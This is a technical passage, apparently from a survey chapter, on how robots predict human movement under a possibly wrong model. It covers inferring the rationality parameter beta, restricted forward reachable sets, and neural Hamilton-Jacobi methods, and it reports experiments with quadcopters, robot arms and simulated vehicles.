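Such a check should also count how often the belief reaches 0.9 for the wrong goal, because the analysis assumes the person's goal is on the list and does not change. Someone walking at +5 degrees to the unlisted vending machine produces the same observations as a hesitant person going to $g_1$. In both cases, a robot that starts from an even prior is 90% sure of $g_1$ after ten steps. If its plan branches at that point, the robot stops guarding against the other possibilities, just as it would if $g_1$ were the true goal.

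## Estimating how far the human model can be trusted

When someone walks to the unlisted vending machine, every step fits both goals on the robot's list badly, but Bayes' rule only compares those goals with each other. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed that the robot also consider the possibility that its model explains little of what the person is currently doing. When the person's actions look improbable, the robot gives that possibility more weight. Its predictions then spread out, and the planner leaves the person more room.

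### Treating beta as unknown

The extra possibility comes from beta. When beta is low, the Boltzmann model gives every action a similar probability, whatever the goal. Designers usually fixed beta in advance. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as an unknown quantity that can change while the person walks. If the robot already knows the goal $g$, it needs a belief over beta alone:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta,g)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta',g)\, b(\beta')}$$

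A step straight towards the goal shifts the belief to high values of beta, and a step away shifts it to low ones. If the robot does not know the goal either, it applies the same rule to every pair of beta and goal, using the joint belief described earlier.

Some human models, such as those whose value function is a neural network, have too many unknown parameters to list every combination in a table. Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a belief over beta only and using the current best estimate of the other parameters. A drop in beta then also indicates when re-estimating the others would be most useful.

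### An example with eight headings

Suppose a person can step in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. The value of a step is the cosine of the angle between the step and the bearing to the goal, so it is 1 for a step straight towards the goal, 0 for a sideways step and −1 for a step directly away from it. The robot knows of one goal and considers two values of beta, 0 for low confidence in the model and 5.5 for high confidence.

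| Angle from the goal | Probability if beta is 0 | Probability if beta is 5.5 | Added to log-odds for high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.125 | 0.710 | 1.74 |
| 45°, either side | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.13 |
| 90°, either side | 0.125 | 0.0029 | −3.76 |
| 135°, either side | 0.125 | 0.00006 | −7.65 |
| 180° | 0.125 | 0.00001 | −9.26 |

The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to high confidence, and the person takes one step at 90 degrees. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.0029 = 0.0026 for high confidence and 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 for low confidence, so the normalized probability of low confidence is 0.83. As a result, the chance that the next step points straight at the goal falls from 65% to 23%, and the chance of another step in the same sideways direction rises from 1.5% to 10%. If the person was only stepping around something and then takes two steps towards the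 goal, the probability of high confidence rises back to 0.87.

This is the behavior Fisac and colleagues wanted, and it occurs because a sideways step is very improbable for someone heading to the goal. A smaller deviation can have the opposite effect. If the person walks steadily at 45 degrees to the goal, towards a place not on the list, each step is slightly more probable under a beta of 5.5 than under a beta of 0. After 20 such steps, the robot's belief in high confidence has risen from 0.9 to 0.99, so it relies more on its model even though the person is ignoring the goal.

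With only two confidence values, the robot can model the person either as heading for the goal quite precisely or as moving at random. Someone who walks steadily 45 degrees off course fits neither description, so the upper value determines how the belief changes. If that value is above about 6.1, each 45-degree step lowers the probability of high confidence. With an upper value of 10, three of these steps raise the probability of low confidence from 0.1 to 0.66.

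A longer list of values removes this sensitivity. Let the robot consider betas of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5.5, all equally probable at first. After 20 steps at 45 degrees, the belief puts 0.90 on a beta of 2, and the forecast for the next step is much wider:

| Heading of the next step | Forecast if beta is 5.5 | Forecast if beta is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the listed goal | 71% | 41% |
| 45° off, the way the person is walking | 14% | 23% |
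| 45° off, on the other side | 14% | 23% |

The forecast is still centered on the listed goal, because changing beta can stretch or narrow it but can't turn it towards where the person is going. The belief settles on a beta of 2 because, at that value, the model correctly predicts how fast the person approaches the goal's side of the room, about 0.7 step lengths per step. The model cannot predict the steady drift to one side. Ten steps later, the person is 7.1 step lengths to the side of the line to the goal. The forecast is centered on that line with a standard deviation of 1.9 step lengths, so the person is 3.8 standard deviations from its center.

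Inferring beta also doesn't prevent false certainty about the goal. Suppose again that the two goals are at ±45 degrees and the person walks at +5 degrees to the vending machine. The value of a step is still its cosine, but the person can now walk in any direction. The robot keeps a joint belief over the two goals and betas of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, starting from equal probabilities. After 20 steps, it gives $g_1$ a probability of 0.99, the same as a robot with fixed heading noise of 45 degrees. Most of that probability is on $g_1$ combined with a beta of 2. The robot becomes this certain because $g_1$ fits the walk better than $g_2$, even when each goal is paired with its best-fitting beta.

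### The 2018 experiment

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on recorded walks. Sixteen people each walked in three settings, for a total of 48 walks, while an infrared motion-capture system measured their positions about 235 times a second. They then replayed each walk in a simulation in which a quadcopter had to cross the same room. They compared three versions of the robot. One inferred beta as it flew, one kept beta at 0.05 and one kept it at 10. For each run they recorded how close the quadcopter came to the person horizontally and how long it took to reach its destination.

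| Setting | Closest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows the goal, and nothing is in the way | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The person walks around a coffee spill the robot can't detect | Largest with inferred beta | Shortest with inferred beta |
| The person visits two known goals, then returns to a starting point that isn't on the list | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred beta than with either fixed value |

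Inferring beta succeeded most clearly in the spill scenario. The robot that inferred beta almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two robots. Being cautious only while the person was behaving unexpectedly worked better than being cautious all the time or never.

The case of the unlisted goal gives weaker support, though this kind of misspecification lasts longest. All three robots kept similar distances from the person, so inferring beta mainly saved time. The distances may have been similar partly because the measure was the closest approach over the whole walk, which could have happened on either of the first two legs, when the person was heading for a goal the robot knew about.

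Fisac and colleagues also chose the two fixed values of beta from opposite extremes of a range. This makes the typical failures easy to see, but they did not test a robot with a well-chosen fixed beta in between. In Yin and colleagues' later simulations, learning beta helped only a little once the model allowed goals to switch. The people in the recordings also could not react to the simulated quadcopter. The human model assumes that people don't react to the robot, but people near a real quadcopter might step aside or stop to look.

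### Why a very low beta can be unsafe

In the spill setting, the robot with beta fixed at 0.05 surprisingly came closer to the person than the robot with inferred beta. It predicted that the person might go almost anywhere, so it should have stayed well clear of them. Fisac and colleagues do not explain this result, but it may come from the way the model combines steps.

The model draws every step independently. Suppose a person takes four 25-centimetre steps a second and beta is 0, so each step goes in a random direction. Random steps mostly cancel, so the forecast for two seconds ahead puts about 86% of the probability within 1 metre of where the person is now. It gives practically no probability to any point 2 metres away, although a person who keeps walking straight will have gone that far. A planner with a 1% threshold would therefore accept a path that crosses the person's line of travel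 2 metres ahead of them in two seconds' time.

A low beta thus spreads out the predictions well for the next step or two, but much less well for a few seconds ahead. It describes someone who keeps changing direction, while most people who depart from a robot's model are walking purposefully somewhere else. Bajcsy lists the independent draws among the method's limitations, and notes that tracking beta compensates for an inaccurate Boltzmann model only by making the robot excessively cautious. In this example, the robot is too cautious close to the person and not cautious enough further away.

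*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the 2018 work and connected it to the forward reachable set, which contains every position the person could reach. Bajcsy's thesis, which includes the extended version, explains the connection. At any finite beta, the Boltzmann model gives every possible action some probability, so with a collision threshold of zero the planner would have to avoid the whole set, apart from small errors due to the grid. With a threshold of 1%, it avoids only part of the set. That part is much larger when beta is 0.05 than when beta is 10, but in both cases it makes up a smaller share of the set the further ahead the robot predicts.

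Bajcsy uses this to give designers a rough indicator of safety, though not a guarantee. A designer can calculate what share of the reachable set the low-confidence forecast will cover when the robot next replans. The closer the share is to one, the safer the current plan is against whatever the person might do before then. If the share is too small, the designer can lower the threshold or have the robot replan sooner.

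The thesis also shows the forecasts second by second as a person walks around the spill. At about six seconds, when the person turns, the set of positions above the 1% threshold becomes much larger, but it still points towards the known goal, as in the example with eight headings. This prediction is right for the spill, because the person then continues to that goal.

The extended version needed only five values of beta, while the 2018 version used about ten. It also applied the method to simulated cars. One car stayed in its lane, one swerved around a pothole and one turned onto an access road that was missing from the map. In the last two cases, the robot's confidence in its model fell as soon as the car left the expected route.

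### Standing in for interactions between people

A drop in beta can also compensate for something the designer deliberately left out of the model. Predicting how several people will move around each other takes a lot of computation, since each person's path depends on everyone else's. Bajcsy and colleagues' 2018 system ignored these interactions. It kept a separate belief about each person's goal and beta, and predicted each person's movement as if they were alone. The researchers hypothesized that when people did affect each other's paths, they would look less predictable, so beta would drop and the forecasts would widen.

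They tried this with two quadcopters and two people, who had to walk around each other to reach opposite parts of a laboratory. As the people began to make way for each other, the forecasts for both became less certain, and the quadcopters gave them more room. One quadcopter waited until a person had gone by. Once the people had passed each other, the forecasts narrowed again and the quadcopters finished their routes. In a larger simulation, five robots crossed a 25-by-20-metre part of a university campus among ten pedestrians programmed to steer away from each other and from the robots. All the robots reached their destinations, the last after 98 seconds.

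Beta responded to the interactions, as the researchers had hoped. Neither test included a robot with a fixed beta for comparison, so it is unknown how much safer this made the robots. The response also comes late by design. When two people walk towards each other in a corridor, the system predicts that they will keep going straight until one of them steps aside, even though it is obvious beforehand that they will have to.

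### Learning preferences with a robot arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the same idea to a robot that learns how someone wants a task done. The unknown parameter is now a list of preference weights, $\theta$, instead of a goal. Each weight says how much the person cares about one feature of the robot arm's path, such as its distance from a laptop. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a path $\xi$, the model is

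$$P(\xi \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi)}}{\int e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\bar\xi)}\,d\bar\xi}$$

and the robot keeps a joint belief over $\theta$ and $\beta$. The minus sign is there because the features measure costs.

Only the product of $\beta$ and the weights $\theta$ appears in this formula. If the robot doubles every weight and halves $\beta$, all the probabilities stay the same, so it could not distinguish the two versions with any amount of data, and a high $\beta$ would mean nothing by itself. Bobu and colleagues solve this by requiring every weight vector to have length one, $\lVert\theta\rVert = 1$. The weights then describe only how much the person cares about each thing relative to the others, and $\beta$ describes how well those preferences explain what the person did. The robot that predicts a walk to a listed goal avoids this problem because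 its designer has fixed the value function and its units.

In the first study, 12 people guided the arm by hand to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights and nine betas between 0.01 and 100. Bobu and colleagues gave people different instructions to see when beta would reveal a missing feature.

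When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot's model included the relevant feature. Ten of the 12 demonstrations each led it to the right weights with a high beta. With all 12 together, it still found the right weights, but with a beta of about 1 instead of 100, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from one's own body, the model had no feature for that, so the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest betas. This correctly indicated that the model couldn't explain what people were doing.

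Bobu and colleagues then repeated the second instruction with the person starting from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. As when someone walks at 45 degrees to a listed goal, a wrong hypothesis fit well enough to raise beta. The robot also made the opposite error. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favored lowering it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot knew the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the weights clearly.

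### Corrections by pushing the arm

People can also correct a robot while it is working, by pushing the arm. The robot has to respond almost immediately, and a full joint belief over continuous weights takes too long to compute. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate beta first, from how efficient the push was. They find the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push $u$, and compute

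$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 5. If the same change in the cup's height would have taken a push of 4.9, the difference between the squares is 0.99. If it would have taken a push of only 1, the difference is 24, and the estimated beta is 24 times lower. In the second case, most of the person's effort went into something other than the cup's height, perhaps something the robot has no feature for.

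The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features can explain the push, and scales its learning accordingly, from no change in the weights at zero to the full change at one. To set up the conversion, the researchers first collected pushes from another 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. Those pushes had significantly higher betas than the rest.

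In the main user study, 12 participants corrected the arm on four tasks with each of two learning methods. One method estimated beta, and the other assumed every push was meaningful. In two tasks the robot had the feature the participants were asked to correct, and in the other two it didn't. The researchers measured regret, the difference in features between the path the robot took and the path it should have taken.

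| Measure | The robot had the feature | The robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated beta (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Less with estimated beta (p = 0.0025) |

In a questionnaire, participants also reported that the robot with estimated beta made fewer changes they hadn't wanted. Their ratings of whether the robot had understood them (p = 0.46) and whether it had done the task the way they wanted (p = 0.35) did not differ significantly. This is consistent with how the method works when the robot has no feature for the cup's angle and someone tries to turn the cup upright. Estimating beta keeps the robot from learning something false about the table, but the robot still doesn't learn about the angle. With only 12 participants, the lack of a significant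 difference when the robot had the feature is weak evidence that estimating beta does no harm.

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method is that the robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis, and so mistake misspecification for slight noise. The risk grows with the number of hypotheses, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong one that happens to fit. They propose collecting more varied input, since a wrong hypothesis that explains one demonstration is unlikely to explain many different ones. This is realistic for a household robot that works with the same person for months, but a robot that meets a stranger in a corridor sees only a few seconds of one walk.

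### What a low beta leaves open

Bobu and colleagues also point out that their method can't tell a missing hypothesis from an error in the Boltzmann model itself. With pedestrians, too, beta may fall because of a spill, an unlisted goal, another person in the way or a poor value function, and the robot's forecast widens in the same way each time. The right prediction depends on the cause, since someone avoiding a spill will soon turn back towards the goal, while someone going to the vending machine won't.

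A robot arm can respond to a low beta without knowing the cause. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the correction and carry on with the task. At a beta of 0, the person's input is equally likely under every set of weights, so the update leaves the belief about the weights unchanged. This is a reasonable default for the arm, but a robot moving among people needs a forecast of their movement because it still has to avoid someone whose behavior it can't explain.

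Tracking errors can also lower beta. Fisac and colleagues used motion capture, which measures positions very precisely, but they note that a robot in a more realistic setting would need other sensors, such as lidar. Suppose errors in the measured positions add random heading errors with a standard deviation of 17 degrees. If the value of a step is the cosine of its angle to the goal, the belief will settle at a beta of about 12 even for someone who walks straight to the goal. Larger errors push beta lower, so a robot with a poor camera may treat everyone as unpredictable.

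Estimating body positions from images raises a similar problem. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) observes that existing estimators of body shape and pose do not separate noise in the observations from uncertainty in the model itself. Some systems for human-robot collaboration therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A robot that tracks beta could similarly, for instance, estimate its measurement noise separately so that it doesn't mistake tracking errors for errors in the human model.

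The basic signal, prediction error, does not depend on the Boltzmann model. *CERNet* (2025) describes a neural network that infers which of many learned motions a robot is performing. Its prediction error tended to be higher when it identified the wrong motion, so the error could serve as a measure of confidence. Lu and colleagues' 2026 system still relies on a joint belief over goals and beta.

With any model, the robot gets the signal only after the person has started to do something unexpected. In the example with eight headings, the forecast gave the first sideways step a probability of 1.5%, and the planner had to use that figure until the step happened. A long stretch of predictable walking makes the robot slower to react. If it starts undecided between high and low confidence and then sees ten steps straight towards the goal, it needs five sideways steps before low confidence becomes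 more probable. Mixing 2% of the initial belief back in before each observation reduces the five sideways steps to two. Even in Bajcsy and colleagues' bookstore simulations, where the person moved to expose the wrong model as fast as possible, detection could take more than two seconds.

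## Planning around every likely action instead of weighing probabilities

A robot that tracks beta widens its forecast only after the person does something unexpected. To prepare beforehand, it can avoid every position the person could reach, however improbable.

### The full forward reachable set

The *full forward reachable set* at a future time $\tau$ contains every position that some sequence of physically possible actions leads to:

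$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{full}}(\tau) = \{x : x = \xi(x_0,\tau,u(\cdot)) \text{ for some } u(\cdot)\}$$

Here $\xi(x_0,\tau,u(\cdot))$ is where the person ends up if they start at $x_0$ and follow the actions $u(\cdot)$ for time $\tau$. For someone who walks at speed $v$ and can turn at any moment, the set is a disk of radius $v\tau$. The definition doesn't use a goal, prior or likelihood, so a wrong belief cannot make the set too small. A plan that stays outside the set at every moment is safe as long as the robot has measured the person's position correctly and the person doesn't exceed the assumed speed.

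Within a few seconds the disk can block the full width of a room. Its edge moves outwards at the person's full speed, so a slower robot can't outrun it. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter planned at up to a quarter of the person's speed. Even if it starts 2 metres away and flies directly away from the person, the disk overtakes it after 2.7 seconds, so no plan longer than that can avoid the set. The person would have to chase the quadcopter to reach it, but the full set includes that possibility.

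### Keeping only the likely actions

Bansal and colleagues propose a middle way in which the robot uses the human model only to rule out very unlikely actions, and treats all the others as equally possible. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, developed the method and tested it further.

The robot first averages each action's probability over the goals, using its belief as weights. It then keeps the actions that reach the threshold $\delta$:

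$$P(u \mid x,b) = \sum_g P(u \mid x,g)\,b(g), \qquad \mathcal{U}(x,b) = \{u : P(u \mid x,b) \ge \delta\}$$

The positions the person can reach with these actions form the *restricted forward reachable set*. Here the threshold applies to the average over all goals, whereas time-to-learn analysis usually applies it to the actions of someone with one assumed goal.

In the two-goal example, the goals are at ±45 degrees and the heading noise has a standard deviation of 45 degrees. A heading straight at one goal has a density of 0.51 per radian under that goal and 0.07 under the other. Walking straight ahead is one standard deviation from both goals, so its density is 0.31 under each. The average weighted by the robot's belief is therefore 0.31 whatever that belief is, so a threshold of 0.2 always keeps this heading.

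Turning straight towards $g_2$ does depend on the belief. If the robot's belief in $g_1$ is 0.99, the density of this turn is 0.99 × 0.069 + 0.01 × 0.508, or about 0.07. A threshold of 0.05 keeps the turn and a threshold of 0.1 discards it. The table gives the full range of headings that each threshold keeps:

| Threshold | Belief in $g_1$ is 0.5 | Belief in $g_1$ is 0.9 | Belief in $g_1$ is 0.99 |
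|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −78° to +78° | −21° to +103° | −17° to +106° |
| 0.1 | −107° to +107° | −50° to +123° | −37° to +126° |
| 0.05 | −126° to +126° | −78° to +140° | −54° to +142° |

At 0.05, the range includes the direct headings to both goals in all three columns, so the forecast covers both goals even if the prior strongly favors the wrong one. At 0.2, the range includes both headings only when the belief is split equally between the goals.

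The person walking at +5 degrees to the unlisted vending machine also stays within the allowed range. As the robot becomes wrongly certain of $g_1$, the density it assigns to their heading rises from 0.31 to 0.34, staying above every threshold in the table. The forecast therefore still includes the person's path, even though the belief is as wrong as before.

If the threshold is too high, the method fails. With an even belief, no heading has a density above 0.31, so a threshold of 0.35 would leave the person with no allowed actions.

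### Updating the belief inside the forecast

The simplest program would work out the allowed actions once, from the current belief, and use them for the whole forecast. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the person picks a new goal at every step. In that forecast, someone who has taken two steps towards the door would be as free to step towards the desk as they were at the start.

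Their method instead uses the joint state from time-to-learn analysis, $z = (x,b)$, so each imagined action changes the belief as well as the person's position. The new belief determines which actions the person may take next.

For example, with a threshold of 0.1 and an even initial belief, two imagined steps straight towards $g_1$ raise the belief in $g_1$ to 0.98. A step straight towards $g_2$ now has a density of 0.077, so the program discards it. But it still allows a step at −38 degrees, which lowers the belief to 0.91 and raises the density of the direct step to 0.108. The person can then head straight for $g_2$ on the next step. At a threshold of 0.2, they would need four steps of gradual turning first. The forecast can therefore cover a change of direction even if the goal is fixed in the human model.

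The computation runs in continuous time, so it needs a rate of change for the belief:

$$\dot b(g) = \gamma\,\big(b_{\text{new}}(g) - b(g)\big) + k(b(g))$$

Here $b_{\text{new}}$ is the result of Bayes' rule, $\gamma$ is the number of observations per second, and $k$ describes how the person's goal may change by itself. If the goal is fixed, $k$ is zero. Otherwise it can pull the belief back towards a fixed distribution, like the forgetting used in ordinary updates. This smooth version changes the belief somewhat less than separate updates do. If the person walks straight towards $g_1$ for one observation interval, it raises an even belief to 0.78, while a single Bayesian update raises it to 0.88.

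The program then solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation for a function $V(\tau,z)$:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(z)} \nabla V \cdot f(z,u) = 0, \qquad V(0,z) = l(z)$$

The function $f$ gives the rate at which an action changes the joint state. The starting function $l$ is zero or negative in a small region around the person's current position and the robot's current belief, and positive elsewhere. As $\tau$ increases, the region where $V$ is zero or negative grows to cover the joint states the person can reach by then. The gradient $\nabla V$ points outwards from this region, so the maximum at each point on the boundary is reached by the allowed action that pushes the boundary outwards fastest.

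The planner needs only the positions from the joint states, so for each future time the program keeps every position that appears in the region with at least one belief and drops the beliefs. The planner treats these positions as obstacles at that time.

### Which paths the set contains

According to Bansal and colleagues, the forecast is reliable if every action with a probability of at least $\delta$ under the person's true goal $g^*$ also has a probability of at least $\delta$ under the robot's belief. The restricted set then contains every position the person can reach using those actions. The allowed actions change with the belief, so for a forecast of several steps the condition has to hold along the whole path.

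A designer can check something simpler. The averaged probability of an action is at least $b(g^*)$ times its probability under $g^*$, so an action always survives if

$$P(u \mid x,g^*) \ge \frac{\delta}{b(g^*)}$$

With an even belief over two goals and a threshold of 0.1, this guarantees that every heading within 61 degrees of the true goal is kept. With ten equally probable goals, an action would need a density of 1 to be sure of being kept, but even the most likely heading has a density of only 0.51. That heading might still be kept if neighbouring goals also make it likely. Adding goals to the list therefore calls for a lower threshold.

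The condition can fail when a person does something that is very unlikely under every goal in the model. Suppose they have forgotten something and turn back the way they came. This heading is 135 degrees from both goals and has a density of about 0.006, whatever the belief. With an even belief and a threshold of 0.2, every allowed first step has some forward component, so the person leaves the predicted set immediately. The next forecast is no better, because the new heading is equally unlikely under both goals and leaves the belief unchanged. A robot following behind could plan to use the space the person is walking back into.

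Inferring beta would help in this case, because the estimate changes when a person's actions fit every goal badly. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest combining the two methods as future work, and Nakamura and Bansal did so in 2022 for a predictor of other drivers.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, while a motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times a second. The robot's model included two possible goals for the person, who instead walked straight between them to a third goal that the model didn't include. The robot's destination was behind the person's starting point, so the two had to pass each other.

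| Predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, with two goals | The robot collided with the person |
| Restricted reachable set | The robot changed course early and reached its destination |
| Full reachable set | The robot left the test area |

The Bayesian predictor gave the straight path too little probability because it treats heading errors as independent, and independent errors mostly cancel over several steps. The restricted set avoids this problem because it never multiplies probabilities across steps, so a heading allowed at one step can be allowed at every step.

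The test demonstrates one situation, which the researchers chose because it exposes the Bayesian predictor's weakness. They give no collision rate over repeated trials. The assumed noise of 45 degrees also suits the method. At 22.5 degrees, walking straight ahead would have a density of only 0.14, and a threshold of 0.2 would discard it.

Bajcsy and colleagues made a broader comparison with simulated walkers. They counted a forecast as accurate if it contained the person's true positions throughout the forecast period, and measured caution by the share of the full reachable set that the forecast covered. The full set scores 100% on both measures. The other predictors assumed two goals and 45 degrees of heading noise, and the restricted set used a threshold of 0.02.

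In the first test, people walked to a listed goal with five levels of noise, from perfectly straight to completely random, with seven walks at each level. The restricted set remained highly accurate at every level and covered about 45% of the full set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian forecast. The most random walks are a fairly easy test, though, because random steps cancel out and the person stays near the start.

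The other two tests used seven unlisted goals and seven obstacles unknown to the predictors. The Bayesian forecast became less accurate the further the person's path departed from the model. The restricted set also lost some accuracy but remained more accurate than the Bayesian forecast. In the obstacle scenario that the paper shows in detail, the person was going to $g_2$, but their detour sharply raised the robot's belief in $g_1$. The Bayesian forecast put most of its probability towards $g_1$, while the restricted set contained the path the person took.

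These results are good evidence that the restricted set covers more unmodeled behavior than the Bayesian forecast at less than half the size of the full set. They are weaker evidence that the extra positions are well chosen, because a forecast that covers twice the area should contain more true paths anyway. The researchers did not compare the restricted set with a Bayesian forecast enlarged to the same size, for instance by assuming more noise.

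### Choosing delta

No formula gives the right threshold. A threshold of 0.1 may look like a 10% risk limit, but it is a limit on the density of a single action. If the belief is even and the person follows the human model exactly, the share of their next steps that the program discards is:

| Threshold | Share of next steps discarded |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 4% |

These figures are not collision probabilities either. A person who takes a discarded step may still end up at a position in the set, because allowed steps also lead there.

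The threshold's value also depends on the units. A density of 0.1 per radian is only 0.0017 per degree. If the program uses 24 headings, 15 degrees apart, the same density gives each heading a probability of about 0.026. A designer who copies a threshold from a paper without checking the units could discard far too many actions or almost none.

Nakamura and Bansal set the limit differently. Their program keeps the central part of the predicted distribution of a driver's steering and acceleration that contains a chosen share of the probability. This avoids the problem with units, but they still chose the share, 7.5%, by comparing the resulting sets with those from an earlier predictor. At full confidence, the program discards the other 92.5% of the probability for each control. At its lowest confidence, it keeps a range that held about 41% of the probability in the original prediction.

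Such a narrow range can still produce a large set, since the imagined driver may steer at its edge for the whole three seconds. The researchers tested the method on two recorded traffic scenes, which they picked because the predictor was likely to fail. The simulated car stopped safely in both scenes with the confidence estimate and crashed in both without it. In the first scene, where another driver made a U-turn, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line with the estimate and 10 metres before it without. The researchers had tuned the lowest confidence value by hand on the same two scenes, so it may not suit others.

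### Losing the probabilities

A planner that uses a restricted set no longer distinguishes likely positions from barely possible ones. In the two-goal example, a threshold of 0.2 lets the imagined person walk at 100 degrees on every step after the first. Someone going to $g_1$ has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of averaging that heading over ten steps, but the planner must avoid the places that heading leads to as strictly as those on the direct route.

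Discarding the probabilities matters most when the set leaves no free path. Without them, a planner has no basis for ranking the positions inside the set, so it can't choose the least risky option. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that some robots need the full distribution. One solution is to use the probabilities to choose among plans and the set to reject unsafe ones.

### Making the computation practical

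The computation grows exponentially with the number of goals, as in time-to-learn analysis, but only in proportion to the length of the forecast. Bajcsy and colleagues present this slower growth with forecast length as an advantage when people can change goals, because their Bayesian predictor became impractical for forecasts beyond 1.8 seconds. That predictor went through every possible sequence of goals, or 2,048 sequences for two goals and 11 steps. A Bayesian program can avoid this by storing one probability for each combination of position and current goal, so the advantage largely depends on how the designer writes the program.

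Neural networks can replace the grid. Nakamura and Bansal used DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled points. They solved a problem with 14 dimensions, while grid methods usually handle only about six. The network learns in advance the reachable sets for many ranges of allowed actions, so the car can check for a collision in 0.0037 seconds. To make this possible, they leave the belief out of the joint state, so the robot updates its confidence between forecasts but not within one.

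In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learned accurate solutions to test problems with up to 80 dimensions. Their method computes backward sets, which contain the states from which a robot can't be sure of avoiding failure. It also requires each action to affect the motion linearly, so that the best action is always at one of its limits. Bayes' rule is not linear in a person's heading, and the restricted set's allowed actions change with the belief, so the method would need adapting before it could compute this kind of forecast.

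*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes the same obstacle more generally, noting that most neural methods assume a formula gives the best action. Accuracy is another concern. *ConDR* (2026) notes that a network gives the exact answer only as its training error approaches zero everywhere, so a real system needs protection against unsafe states that the network classifies as safe. In a forecast of human movement, the corresponding error would be leaving out positions the person can reach.

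### Smaller sets without a belief

Other recent methods make reachable sets cheaper by leaving the belief out altogether. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn the allowed actions from what each driver has done so far. Their program fits an ellipse around the driver's observed accelerations and enlarges it whenever a new one falls outside. The planner combines a normal path with a backup path that avoids the resulting reachable set. In simulated driving, they compared it with two variants:

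| What the backup path avoids | Collision rate | Closest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single predicted path for each driver | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Reachable set from learned accelerations | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |
| Reachable set from worst-case accelerations | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |

Planning with the learned set avoided collisions while giving up little speed. The method is weakest at a driver's first sudden maneuver, because the ellipse starts deliberately small, at 0.2 metres per second squared forwards or backwards. Yang and colleagues state that their safety guarantee depends on the learned set being right. The set also never shrinks, so one hard stop makes the planner more cautious about that driver from then on.

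A simpler shape can also save time. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) uses zonotopes, a type of polygon or polyhedron that a computer can project forward in time with little computation. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, compute only how far another vehicle can travel in one direction, such as towards the robot. This took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.46 for the full reachable set. The estimated distance was up to 4.8% shorter than the full set gave, so a planner would need a safety margin. The method is slower than computing the full set when the robot needs three or more directions.

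*HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full set and changes the planner's rule instead. Its drone computes where a person could be and where the drone could still go. The two sets may overlap, and the planner rejects an action only if the drone's set would fall entirely inside the person's, leaving the drone nowhere safe to go. This removes much of the excess caution, since the drone can choose a free part of its set after seeing where the person went. The planner can still use a forecast to choose efficient paths, but its safety rule relies only on the person's current position and assumed limits on how they move.

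They tested it in simulation against 50 recorded human movements, with deliberately inaccurate forecasts. The drone always stayed at least half a metre from people and reached its goal in 94% of runs with one person and 93% with two. A planner that relied on the forecast kept that distance in only 90% of runs with one person and 89% with two. In a corridor 2 metres wide, the new planner kept its distance in every run and reached the goal in 82%. On a real drone, it ran for eight trials of about a minute each, and nobody had to intervene.

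The recorded people could not react to the drone. The safety proof holds only if people stay within the assumed limits, including a top speed of 1 metre per second, which a brisk walker would exceed. Beyond the next 25 milliseconds, the proof also assumes that the planner will keep finding an acceptable action. Schaefer and colleagues found that the planner did in all normal runs, but they did not prove that it always will.

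## Safety controllers that depend on the belief

Most forward reachable sets leave out how people and robots respond to each other. A pedestrian usually steers around a robot, and a robot can brake or swerve when a person does something unexpected. A controller that accounts for both responses can let the robot work closer to people. But it needs a model of how the person will respond, so a wrong belief can again put that person in danger.

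### When people react to the robot

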